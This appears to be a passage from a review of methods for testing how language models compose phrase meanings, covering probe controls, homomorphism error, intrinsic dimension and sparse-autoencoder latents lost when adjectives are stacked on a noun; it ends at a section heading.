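Researchers can test one of the rules from the previous section on a language model by comparing the vector the rule predicts for "yellow shovel" with the vector the model actually produces. But the two can easily match for other reasons. The phrase shares words with its parts, a flexible probe can fit almost any set of vectors, and many models give similar vectors to unrelated texts. A well-designed test has to rule out these explanations.

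### Which phrases, and which vector?

Minimal pairs are texts that differ in one controlled way, such as "yellow shovel" and "old shovel". They are useful because anything the two texts share affects both measurements. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses them to evaluate a probe for grammaticality. The probe gives each sentence a probability of being grammatical, and the score is the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence gets the higher probability. An unusual topic might lower both probabilities but needn't change which is higher. Bolik and colleagues extend the idea to stacked modifiers with their adjective chains.

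Adding adjectives also changes the noun's position. "Shovel" is the second word of "yellow shovel" and the third word of "old yellow shovel", so a probe that distinguishes the two phrases might only be detecting that difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising where a state came from. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained new probes on them. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers testing adjective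 chains could put filler words before the shorter phrases to keep the noun in the same position.

Researchers also have to decide which vector represents the whole phrase. In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2 using either the last-layer vector at a single token (the last token in GPT-2, a special first token in the other models) or the average of the last-layer vectors at all tokens. With averages, the vectors of longer phrases were easier to predict from those of their parts, while the single-token vectors showed no consistent trend with length.

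Averaging can make prediction easy even if the model combines nothing. If every word kept the same vector in every phrase, then

$$\text{avg}(\text{old yellow shovel}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{old} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{avg}(\text{yellow shovel})$$

would hold exactly. In a left-to-right model, the vector at the last word of the phrase is a better target, because it doesn't include the other words' vectors by construction.

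### Testing on new combinations

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned the comparison into a general score, the tree reconstruction error. The researcher chooses a distance δ and a rule for combining vectors, written ∗. An algorithm then searches for one vector η per part, so that the combined vectors come as close as possible to the model's own. For one phrase, the remaining error is

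$$\delta\big(r(\text{yellow shovel}),\ \eta_{\text{yellow}} * \eta_{\text{shovel}}\big)$$

The search finds the part vectors, which needn't match the vectors the model gives to "yellow" and "shovel" on their own. The rule ∗ needs limits for the same reason as *G*. Andreas proves that if ∗ can be chosen freely and no two inputs have the same analysis into parts, the error can always reach zero.

A probe should be tested on new combinations of words that appeared in its training data, but never together. A demanding version for stacked modifiers is to fit the probe on phrases with one adjective and test it on phrases with two, as Vecchi and colleagues did with corpus vectors.

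Liu and Neubig divided about 823,000 phrases of all grammatical types into two parts each, based on syntax. They repeatedly trained their probes on 90% of the phrases and kept the rest for testing and tuning. This random split doesn't guarantee that the test phrases are new combinations. Some phrases in the collection are nested inside others, so a probe could be tested on "the old yellow shovel" after training on "old yellow shovel". But the probe that worked best could gain little from this overlap, because it only multiplied each part's vector by a single number and added a fixed offset. For BERT, the numbers were 12 for the left part and 20 for the right. A probe with a full matrix for each part would need a stricter split.

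The predictions had high cosines with the actual vectors, but most of the models give high cosines for unrelated phrases too. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by dividing the probe's error by its error when the target was a random phrase. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) similarly corrects Andreas's score, dividing the error for an image's real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones. A ratio near 1 means the real attributes predict no better than random ones.

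A good ratio may have little to do with meaning. Liu and Neubig matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same structure and similar frequency, such as "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners", and asked people to rate how much of each phrase's meaning comes from its parts. Matching for frequency mattered because people in earlier datasets had rated frequent two-word phrases as more compositional, so a probe could agree with them just by tracking frequency. On the matched set, the correlation between the probes' scores and the human ratings was at most 0.19. A rule can therefore predict vectors fairly well on average without distinguishing literal phrases from idioms.

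### How much does the probe learn by itself?

If a probe labels words' parts of speech with 97% accuracy, the activations might represent parts of speech, or the probe might recognise each word and recall its label from training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise labels. They assigned each word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so "shovel" might always count as an adverb. Since no rule connects the words with their labels, the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

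Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that is not a transformer.

| Probe | Word-class accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is barely better than the linear one at the real task, but it's much better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units reduced the memorising with almost no loss of accuracy.

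Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The same ambiguity affects Dhar and colleagues' finding that their probes for adjective inferences typically did best in intermediate layers. The model may relate adjective and noun most clearly in those layers, or a probe may be able to identify the two words most easily there.

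Selectivity remains a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy. But low selectivity is hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random word-class labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real labels. It was the least selective probe in the study by this measure, yet another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains that activations can still contain what the control task needs when the labels are random. Those labels depend only on which word it is, and activations usually contain that information.

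An alternative is to measure how efficiently a probe learns. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well gets a worse score. Liu and Neubig applied this idea to phrase vectors by training each probe on different amounts of the training data, from 0.005% to 100%. The simple probe with two weights and an offset still performed best in most cases.

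Shuffling labels is another common control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole series of labels between sequences, which breaks their link to the activations. On a parity task (tracking whether a count is odd or even), the control probes' average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. The equivalent for a probe that predicts phrase vectors is to train it on wrong pairings, such as "yellow" and "shovel" as the input and the vector for "large dog" as the target.

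### Familiar words and changed contexts

A pretrained model may have seen the test phrase, or at least its words, many times. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) tests how much the words matter by replacing some of them with items the models hadn't seen in pretraining. The accuracy of pretrained models dropped sharply, while models without pretraining did about as well as before. So a pretrained model's score on such a test can partly reflect familiar vocabulary. But using unfamiliar words adds a difficulty, because a model has to learn what a word means before it can combine it with others. Training a model from scratch is the cleanest way to control what it has seen.

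Any word placed before "shovel" can change the vector at "shovel", so a difference between "shovel" and "yellow shovel" isn't by itself evidence that the model has represented a colour. Comparing "yellow shovel" with "that shovel" would help separate the effect of the colour from the effect of having any word there.

*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) uses comparison phrases to judge whether adding the embeddings of "red" and "ball" gives a good representation of "red ball". In embedding models from Google and Mistral, the similarity to "red ball" ran roughly in this order, from highest to lowest:

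- "red-colored ball"
- the sum of "red" and "ball"
- "ball is red-colored" or "color of ball is red"
- "red" alone or "ball" alone
- "color of door is green"

The sum comes almost as close as a phrase with practically the same meaning, which is good evidence for addition with a single adjective. The sentence about the door shows how similar an unrelated description of colour would be. But none of the comparisons rearranges the same words, so they don't show how much of the similarity comes from shared words.

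### Homomorphism error

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, apply the algebraic idea of composition directly to modifiers. For a modifier *m* and an expression *e*, they define the error at layer ℓ as

$$\text{HE}^{\text{mod}}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{(m,e)}\Big[d\big(\Phi_\ell(m(e)),\ \star^m_\ell(\Phi_\ell(e))\big)\Big]$$

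Here Φ gives the model's vector for an expression, *d* is a distance, and 𝔼 is the average over many pairs. Each modifier has its own probe, the operator ⋆, much like Baroni and Zamparelli's matrix for each adjective. If *m* is "twice", the same operator has to map the vector for "jump" to the vector for "jump twice", and the vector for "walk" to the vector for "walk twice". An and Du use mean squared error as the distance. They fit three kinds of operator and report their average error: linear, bilinear (based on products of vector entries) and a small neural network.

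The phrases come from an artificial language modelled on SCAN, a set of commands for testing whether models handle new combinations. "Jump twice" means "jump jump", and "look then walk" means "look walk". An and Du call basic actions such as "jump" primitives. They also measure a sequence error for "then", which joins two expressions. In some experiments they insert meaningless tokens at random positions in the training commands. For example, "foo jump bar thrice then look baz" should still produce three jumps and a look.

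The models are small transformers with 128 entries per vector, trained from scratch so that pretraining can't contaminate the test. The experiments took about half an hour in total on one Apple M1 chip. To measure generalisation, An and Du trained the models on commands whose maximum length ranged from one to four primitives, then tested them on commands with 5 to 12.

| Training condition | Modifier error | Accuracy on long commands |
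|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 layers | differences of about 0.001 | about 40–60% |
| At most one primitive per command | 0.015–0.018 | 35–47% |
| Up to two or more primitives | 0.005–0.007 | 40–60% |
| No noise tokens | about 0.002 | about 47% |
| 15 noise tokens | about 0.012 | about 42% |

Depth made little difference. Models trained only on commands with one primitive did worse because such commands can't contain "then". With added noise, the modifier error rose about sixfold and accuracy fell by about five points, while the sequence error stayed fairly stable. A curve fitted to the modifier error across the noise levels accounted for 73% of the variation in average accuracy (R² = 0.73). A workshop version, *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models* (An and Du, 2026), reports the same figure.

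In the longer paper, An and Du also tried to reduce the error during training. They added the modifier error, averaged over two layers, to the usual loss for predicting the next token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{HE}^{\text{mod}}_2 + \text{HE}^{\text{mod}}_4\big)$$

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. With five random seeds, the penalty reduced the modifier error (p = 0.00011) and improved accuracy on the long commands (p = 0.023). The sequence error also fell, although the penalty didn't target it.

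### What does a low homomorphism error mean?

The main difficulty is how An and Du define the vector for "jump twice". They take the average of the vectors at its two tokens:

$$h_{\text{jump twice}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(h_{\text{jump}} + h_{\text{twice}}\big)$$

In the training experiment, the operator receives both token vectors as input, and the target is their average. For (1, 3) and (3, 1), the target is (2, 2). An operator that halves each vector and adds the halves gets this exactly right, and it would do so for any two vectors, including random ones. The operator can therefore score perfectly whether or not the model composes anything, and any remaining error measures how well the fitting process found this solution.

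The general formula gives the operator only the vector for "jump". This is more demanding, but half of the target is still the input itself, so the operator only has to predict the vector at "twice". Using that vector alone as the target would avoid the problem, since it is the only one that can reflect both words.

The error may still vary between models for other reasons. Mean squared error depends on the size of the vectors, so halving all of them would cut a linear operator's error to a quarter without changing how the model combines words. Noise may also make a word's vectors vary more from command to command, which would make them harder to fit. A purely bilinear operator generally can't compute an average, so it could contribute much of the reported error. An and Du fit the operators on examples from the training data and don't describe a separate set of combinations for testing them.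 They also don't compare the error with that of an untrained model or of mismatched pairs.

These problems also affect the training result. The penalty could help by making vectors smaller or more uniform. This is a common way to improve generalisation, and it would also explain why the sequence error fell. An and Du compared their method with training without a penalty. A penalty on mismatched pairs would be a better comparison, because it would show whether the link between a modifier and its expression matters.

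The 0.73 correlation between error and accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the curve was fitted to 16 noise levels and not tested on others, and noise could raise the error and lower the accuracy separately. The error values are also hard to compare across experiments. Four-layer models trained on up to two primitives without noise had an error of 0.005 to 0.007 in one experiment and about 0.002 in another, although the settings appear to be the same.

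Five seeds are too few for a firm conclusion. *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (2026) averages the results within each of 100 independently trained models and calculates its confidence intervals from those 100 averages. It treats the model as the unit of analysis because testing one model on more phrases doesn't show how much another training run would differ. An and Du also compared results seed by seed, which is the right approach, but they had only five pairs.

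For stacked modifiers, the experiments provide no direct evidence. The grammar allows "jump twice thrice", but each measured example contains one primitive and one modifier. A test of stacking would compare the model's vector for "jump twice thrice" with

$$\star^{\text{thrice}}\big(\star^{\text{twice}}(\Phi(\text{jump}))\big)$$

using operators fitted only on single modifiers. "Twice" and "thrice" would also be a poor choice for testing order, since both orders give six jumps.

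The accuracy test doesn't fill this gap, because it measures how well models handle longer commands. A model could interpret "jump twice" perfectly and still fail on a chain of twelve actions joined by "then".

### Counting dimensions instead of fitting a probe

Fitting an operator causes several of these problems. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) avoids them by measuring the intrinsic dimension of a model's vectors, which is the number of values needed to specify where a vector lies within the set. A coiled spring takes up three dimensions of space, but one number is enough to locate a point along the wire, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. If a few independent choices generate all the sentences in a dataset, a model that represents this structure should produce vectors with a low intrinsic dimension.

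The researchers estimated it from the distances between neighbouring vectors. For each vector, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the intrinsic dimension is *I*, the chance that this ratio exceeds μ is

$$P(\text{ratio} > \mu) = \mu^{-I}$$

So the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a line, a quarter of those on a surface, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. For comparison, Lee and colleagues measured the linear dimension, the number of straight directions needed to account for 99% of the variance. For the spring, it would be up to 3.

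Their artificial grammar does stack adjectives. Its longest sentence pattern puts up to three before a noun, as in "The kind French baker pets the small rough red dog then calls the tall clever Danish singer." The adjectives follow normal English order, and each word category has 50 possible members.

Lee and colleagues varied the number of free combinations by tying neighbouring words together. In the freest dataset, they chose every word independently. In the next, they chose words in fixed pairs, so that "kind" might come before "French" but never before "Danish". In the other two, they used fixed groups of three and four. They count 12, 6, 4 and 3 free choices in the four datasets, although the pattern has 13 open slots. Each word's frequency is the same in all four. They also made a version of each dataset with the words in every sentence shuffled. For each sentence, they recorded the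 vector at the last token.

The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and several sizes of Pythia, a model family with published checkpoints from throughout training. In the fully trained models, datasets with more free choices had a higher intrinsic dimension, and this held at every layer in the Pythia models that the paper examines most closely. But the intrinsic dimension didn't equal the number of choices. It was about 25 higher for the dataset with 12 choices than for the one with 3, so it must have been over 25 for the dataset with 12.

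Model size had little effect on the intrinsic dimension, which stayed in the tens even as the number of entries in the vectors grew. The linear dimension rose in proportion to the number of entries, reaching the thousands in larger models. A larger model therefore spreads its vectors over more directions, but roughly the same number of values can describe them.

Early in training, the intrinsic dimension fell sharply. After about 1,000 steps, it began to spread out across layers, just as scores on language benchmarks started to improve. Datasets with more free choices had a higher intrinsic dimension even before the models had learned much about language. This difference first appeared in both normal and shuffled sentences. By the end of training, it had mostly disappeared for shuffled sentences but remained strong for normal ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the architecture initially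 preserves the variety of the words, and that training adds features related to meaning.

The shuffled sentences are the main evidence for this conclusion. In trained models, shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension but raised the linear dimension. The researchers also compressed each dataset with gzip, a standard compression program, to measure how varied its word sequences were. The linear dimension tended to rise with the compressed size, and the rank correlation was at least 0.86 in seven of the nine models. The intrinsic dimension showed no significant correlation with compressed size. More free choices raise both measures, while shuffling raises the compressed size and lowers the intrinsic dimension. These effects can cancel out when all the datasets are compared together, so the lack of correlation doesn't mean the intrinsic dimension is insensitive to word combinations.

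Shuffling a sentence removes its meaning, but it also produces text unlike what the model usually processes. Lee and colleagues suggest that this unfamiliarity may prevent the model from integrating the words. The drop in intrinsic dimension could therefore reflect a general failure to process strange text rather than a specific loss of composition.

The study also reveals little about how adjectives combine with each other. The tied groups can cross phrase boundaries, joining "baker" to "pets" as well as "kind" to "French", so the results concern the number of choices in a whole sentence. Tying only the adjectives before one noun would test stacks more directly. Even then, the dimension alone couldn't show which rule the model uses, since adding the vector for "rough" and using it to transform "red dog" could both produce vectors with the same number of degrees of freedom.

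## What happens to a noun's features as adjectives are stacked on it?

Bolik and colleagues ran the most direct test of stacked adjectives so far. They gave eight language models phrases with up to five adjectives and checked whether the latents active on the bare noun stayed active. Typically, between 20% and 60% of them switched off, whereas under the union of properties nearly all of them should have stayed active.

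So signatures don't just gain latents as adjectives are added. It is much less clear that the adjectives' meaning causes this, because many latents also switch off when the added words are unrelated to the noun.

### The chains and the models

Each of the 200 chains has one noun and five adjectives, typically for properties such as colour, size and condition. A chain starts with the bare noun and gains one adjective at a time, which makes six phrases. The researchers put each phrase into the sentence "This is a ..." and recorded which latents were active at the noun. If a noun spans several tokens, its signature includes every latent active on any of them.

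Recording at the noun keeps the word constant, so any difference between two signatures of "shovel" must come from the words before it or from its new position in the sentence. The signatures exclude a latent for "yellow" that is active only at the word "yellow".

The word order is slightly unclear. Bolik and colleagues describe the adjectives as prefixes, but their formula puts each new adjective directly before the noun. Read literally, it would turn "yellow shovel" into the less natural "yellow old shovel". They don't compare different orders of the same adjectives, so the study can't show whether the noun's signature depends on order.

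The models come with several kinds of SAE, which differ in how they choose the active latents:

| Language model | Latents in the SAE | Which latents are active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B) | 16,000 or 262,000 | those above a learned threshold (JumpReLU) |
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 or 128,000 | the *k* highest (TopK) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 or 128,000 | JumpReLU in the paper's table, TopK in its text |
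| Mistral 7B | 65,000 | all with a positive value (ReLU) |

The Gemma SAEs also come in three densities, with targets of about 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 active latents. The most detailed results are for the smallest Gemma model, with its densest 16,000-latent SAE.

### Counting the lost latents

The lost-latent rate is the share of the bare noun's latents that are inactive once the phrase has *k* adjectives. If $S_\ell(t)$ is the noun's signature at layer ℓ in phrase *t*, and $t_0$ is the bare noun, then

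$$\mathcal{R}^{(k)}_\ell = \frac{|S_\ell(t_0) \setminus S_\ell(t_k)|}{|S_\ell(t_0)|}$$

The numerator counts latents that are in the first signature but not in the second. Bolik and colleagues also calculate a stepwise rate, which compares each phrase with the one just before it. Here is an invented example with numbered latents:

| Phrase | Active at "shovel" | Lost since the bare noun | Lost since the previous phrase |
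|---|---|---|---|
| shovel | 3, 8, 12, 20, 41 | | |
| yellow shovel | 3, 8, 20, 57, 60 | 12 and 41 (40%) | 12 and 41 (40%) |
| old yellow shovel | 3, 12, 20, 57, 60, 71 | 8 and 41 (40%) | 8 (20%) |

Adding "old" switches off latent 8 but brings back latent 12, so the lost-latent rate stays at 40% even though the signature has changed. The rate also ignores new latents, such as 57, 60 and 71. It therefore tests only whether adjectives remove latents from the noun's signature, which is half of the union of properties. The other half is that an adjective such as "yellow" adds its own latents to the signature, and Bolik and colleagues don't measure this in the language models.

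### How much does each adjective remove?

Most of the loss comes with the first adjective. The loss is smaller in early layers and tends to level off at around 50% in deep ones. Some growth with depth is expected, because little information from the adjective can have reached the noun's vector in the first few layers. Bolik and colleagues suggest that the early layers deal mainly with the words themselves, and that the model later shifts to a different representation of the object.

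Going from one adjective to five raises the loss rate by "roughly 20 percent". The researchers don't say whether this means a fifth of the original rate or 20 percentage points, so a 50% loss could become 60% or 70%. Either way, the rate rises noticeably more slowly after the second adjective.

The stepwise rates fit this pattern. Adding the first adjective usually removes the largest share of latents, and each later adjective removes a smaller but still substantial share. Bolik and colleagues tentatively suggest that the first adjective may change the representation from an isolated noun to a description, which later adjectives only refine. They also suggest that the model may handle a long run of adjectives as a list, in which one more item makes little difference.

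The flattening could also have more mundane explanations. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes directly after "a", and the first adjective separates them. A latent that responds to a noun right after an article would switch off at that point, whichever adjective was added, so a second adjective could not reduce it further. The most fragile latents may also switch off first, leaving those of the bare noun's latents that changes to the phrase don't easily disturb.

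Some losses may be correct. The word "banana" probably activates a latent for yellow, which "green banana" should switch off. Similarly, a broken umbrella is still an umbrella but no longer keeps off rain. The union of properties assumes that compatible adjectives leave all of a bare noun's properties intact, which is doubtful for adjectives of colour and condition. The study doesn't report separate loss rates for different kinds of adjective, which would help test this.

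### Would any other words have done the same?

Bolik and colleagues didn't try a neutral prefix. That is the biggest gap in the study, because any added word can change the noun's vector.

The nearest substitute is Mei and Ma's *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They took 1,000 short texts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater", and changed the words or punctuation around a fixed target phrase. They then calculated the share of latents that switched off at the phrase's last token, the same calculation as the lost-latent rate. The averages below cover 27 SAEs on eight language models, six of which Bolik and colleagues also tested.

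| Change to the text | Latents lost |
|---|---|
| An unrelated sentence at the start | 46.9% |
| A competing task that the model should ignore | 48.7% |
| An instruction such as "Restate and answer this same request:" | 45.1% |
| A wrapper such as "Prompt:" | 47.8% |
| Extra punctuation | 18.7% |
| A substituted word, such as "Olivia" for "Maya" | 13.3% |

An opening sentence about an office window, unrelated to Maya's tickets, switched off nearly half of the latents at the target. A first adjective caused about as large a loss in the deep layers of Bolik and colleagues' models. Much of the apparent effect of "yellow" could therefore come from having more text before the noun.

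The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. Mei and Ma's texts are longer, their SAEs are different, and an adjective is closer to its noun than an opening sentence is. They found that longer stretches of unrelated text generally caused larger changes, so adding a single neutral word might cause a loss of much less than 47%. The smaller edits suggest the loss could be under 20%.

Paraphrases give another point of comparison. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared 300 English sentences with rewordings that keep the meaning. At the last token of each sentence, the signatures in Gemma 3 27B had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.63, which is the number of latents two signatures share divided by the number active in either. For two signatures of equal size, a similarity of *J* means that the share of latents lost is

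$$1 - \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

With *J* at 0.63, that comes to about 23%. So changing the wording without changing the meaning produces roughly the same loss as the lower end of Bolik and colleagues' range.

A filler word would be a better control. For example, "And this is a shovel" has as many words before the noun as "This is a yellow shovel".

The study has no human judgements of the adjective phrases either, although its abstract describes a mismatch between changes in the signature and "human judgements of conceptual change". For that comparison, the researchers relied on their own intuition about yellow shovels. They do use human ratings in a separate experiment on single words. Psychologists had collected these ratings by asking people how typical various items are of a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The overlap between the signatures of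 an item and its category had almost no correlation with the ratings, which is a mismatch with human judgement, but the experiment didn't involve modifiers.

### Can a sparse autoencoder preserve a union at all?

SAEs might lose latents even if the language model simply added features together. Bolik and colleagues tested this with a toy model in which they knew the true features. They chose nearly perpendicular directions as the features and made artificial activations by adding some of them together, with each feature present 20% of the time. They trained ordinary ReLU SAEs on these activations.

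Each SAE was tested on one feature alone, another feature alone, and the two together. Suppose the first feature activates latents 1 and 4, the second activates latent 7, and the pair activates latents 1 and 7. The expected union is 1, 4 and 7. Recall is the share of expected latents that appear, here two out of three. Precision is the share of the pair's active latents that belong to the expected union, here 100%. The Jaccard similarity is also two out of three.

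All three scores were typically between 0.8 and 1.0 for toy models with 10, 50 or 100 features in 50 dimensions. Narrow SAEs on the 10-feature model scored lowest. Their recall fell because some expected latents didn't activate, but their precision stayed close to 1 because few unexpected ones did. The missing latents may be due to hedging, where a latent mixes several features.

The researchers also tried larger toy models, with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features. The scores were poor when the SAE was far too small, but improved sharply once it had roughly as many latents as features. With 5,000 features, even somewhat smaller SAEs did well. In another version, which used directions from a real Gemma SAE as the features, the scores dipped at about 200 latents and recovered in wider SAEs.

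These results show that an SAE can preserve the union when the underlying activation is a sum. The toy model's activations are sums by construction, so they provide no evidence about whether a language model adds "yellow" to "shovel". The toy model also tests only pairs of features, which correspond at best to one adjective and a noun.

The artificial activations are unrealistic in other ways. Their features occur independently of each other, whereas shovels and digging tend to occur together. The toy model with 5,000 features also has an average of 1,000 present at once, while even the densest Gemma SAEs have a target of 60 to 150 active latents. Bolik and colleagues report similar results at other densities in the small version. But the test inputs contain only one or two features, far fewer than nearly all the activations the SAEs were trained on.

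There is a simpler reason a TopK SAE can't produce the union. If exactly *k* latents are active on both "shovel" and "yellow shovel", every new latent must replace an old one. With *k* = 32, a phrase that gains eight latents must lose eight, so the lost-latent rate is 25% however well the model combines the words.

Strictly, this applies only when the budget is full. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes TopK SAEs that select the *k* highest latents and then set any negative ones to zero. If some of the selected latents are negative, a new latent can become active without displacing an active one.

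When an SAE has a fixed limit on how many latents can be active, a latent can switch off even though its own value hasn't changed, because others have overtaken it. Huang and colleagues found that rewording the text switched off 94.1% of the latents nearest the cutoff in a GPT-2 SAE of this kind, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. A lost latent in GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that the model has dropped a feature. But the limit can't be the main cause of the losses in general, since the Gemma and Mistral SAEs have no such limit and show similar losses.

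### Were the lost latents active earlier?

Bolik and colleagues next checked whether the lost latents had been active in earlier layers of the same phrase. For example, if a latent was active in layer 10 for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel", they applied the layer 10 SAE to the activations from "yellow shovel" in all earlier layers.

In Gemma 3 270M, few of the latents lost in early layers had been active before. The share rose to about 60% in the middle layers and then fell again. It fell even though later layers have more layers before them, and so more chances for a latent to have been active. The other models differed:

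- The larger Gemma models and GPT-2 generally peaked at 50% to 80% in the middle layers.
- Llama stayed at around 40% throughout.
- Mistral reached about 80%, but it has SAEs for only a few layers.

In most of the Gemma SAEs, the results were nearly the same when the researchers looked only at the noun. So the latent had usually been active at "shovel" itself before switching off there, which would make sense if the noun's vector starts out close to a bare noun's and changes as the model adds information from the adjective. In the early layers of GPT-2 and Llama, more of the earlier activity was on other words.

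Bolik and colleagues conclude that the model still uses many of the lost latents. This goes further than their evidence, because they read activations without changing them. The check also depends on an SAE working outside the layer it was trained for. Other researchers have used SAEs this way, but it would help to know how often the check finds earlier activity for randomly chosen latents.

### Did they fade or get pushed away?

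A latent's pre-activation is its value before the SAE sets low values to zero. If it is strongly negative, the activation vector points away from what the latent detects, which Bolik and colleagues interpret as suppression. If it is near zero, the vector hardly points toward or away from what the latent detects.

They count a pre-activation as near zero if it is between −θ and θ. For JumpReLU SAEs, θ is the threshold the latent must exceed to become active. For the other SAEs, they set θ to 0.1.

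About 80% of the previously active latents that Gemma 3 270M lost were near zero at the noun, and only a few were negative. In a middle layer, about 60 of every 100 lost latents had been active earlier, and roughly 48 of those 60 ended up near zero. Results were broadly similar for Llama and most of the other Gemma SAEs.

This is good evidence that adjectives rarely push the noun's latents strongly negative in these models, but it doesn't show that the latents fell all the way to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a latent that drops from 0.6 to 0.4 switches off and counts as near zero, although it keeps two thirds of its value. Bolik and colleagues don't report how active the lost latents were initially, so many may have been only just above the threshold.

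Mistral and GPT-2 don't fit the pattern, but the type of SAE may explain why. Nearly all the previously active latents that Mistral lost were negative. Its SAE switches a latent off only at zero or below, so an inactive latent counts as near zero only if it is between −0.1 and 0. How narrow that range is depends on the scale of the activations. The researchers justify 0.1 with an argument about angles and acknowledge that the choice is pragmatic.

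In GPT-2, neither group accounted for many of the lost latents. At a single token, a lost latent outside both groups must have a pre-activation above 0.1. This is possible in a TopK SAE because a clearly positive latent still switches off if *k* others are higher. Many of GPT-2's lost latents may have switched off this way.

Bolik and colleagues checked whether latents that had been inactive in every earlier layer had been consistently near zero or consistently negative in those layers. In Gemma 3 270M, most were neither, so their values must have moved between the two ranges or differed from word to word.

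The researchers present the results of these checks for a single adjective. They found only moderately small differences when they repeated the checks with two to five adjectives, so the origin of the lost latents doesn't seem to depend much on the number of adjectives.

### Is interference enough to explain the losses?

Interference between features could also switch latents off. Suppose a latent for digging has a value of 0.3, and the "yellow" direction has a slight negative overlap with it, so each unit of yellow lowers the value by 0.2. Adding two units of yellow takes the latent to −0.1 and switches it off. The SAE then no longer detects digging, even though the model has removed nothing about it.

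Bolik and colleagues tested whether this kind of interference could produce losses as large as those they had found. They added random combinations of up to 2,000 latent directions to the activation at a bare noun, with 50 random runs per noun. They tried positive amounts only, negative amounts only, and a mixture.

In the Gemma models, random additions of positive amounts caused losses comparable to those from real adjectives in some early and middle layers. Negative and mixed amounts generally caused much smaller losses. Losses from real adjectives also grow with depth, which the random additions didn't reproduce. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, all three kinds of addition caused high losses. The researchers conclude that interference probably contributes but doesn't fully explain the losses, because its effects differ so much between models while the losses from real adjectives are similar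 across them.

The size of the additions makes even the partial match hard to interpret. The researchers scaled each addition to the length of the original activation. If the two are at right angles, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original, however many latent directions went into the addition. Nothing in the experiment ties this rotation to the change that "yellow" causes. A fairer test would match the size of the addition to the measured difference between "shovel" and "yellow shovel".

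Similar trends also appeared in SAEs designed to reduce absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one.

Finally, they checked whether the lost latents were harder to interpret. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent from texts that activate it, then use the description to predict which other texts would activate it. Latents that switched off after the first adjective tended to score slightly lower on this test than those that stayed active, but the averages were often within each other's error bars.

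## When a feature disappears, what has been lost?

When Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to a noun, typically 20% to 60% of the noun's latents switched off. There are three main explanations. The language model may represent a yellow shovel without some of the features it uses for a plain one. Or the features may all still be there, but the SAE represents them with different latents, because its latents don't match the model's features one to one. Or the SAE may have a suitable latent that its encoder fails to activate.

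A feature's disappearance is evidence of how the model combines words only if the model's own features have changed. It can also result from mismatched latents or encoder errors, which are faults in the tool used to measure those features.

### A latent just below its threshold

A latent for digging in a JumpReLU SAE might have a threshold of 1.0. On "shovel" its detector gives a reading of 1.2, so the latent is active. Adding "yellow" lowers the reading by 0.3, to 0.9. This is below the threshold, so the latent outputs zero and counts as lost, although three quarters of the reading remains.

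The reading alone can't show why it fell. Interference from 2 units of yellow, with an overlap of −0.15, could explain the whole drop:

$$1.2 + 2 \times (-0.15) = 0.9$$

The model would then have kept "digging" at full strength. If it had instead reduced "digging" to 0.9 units and the directions had not overlapped, the reading would have been the same.

A real reduction in a feature could also be correct. For example, the yellow feature could weaken for "green banana" because a green banana isn't yellow. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives the similar example of a toy lion, whose vector might lose features for ferocious, dangerous and large, and gain features for cuddly and soft.

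### When a specific latent takes over

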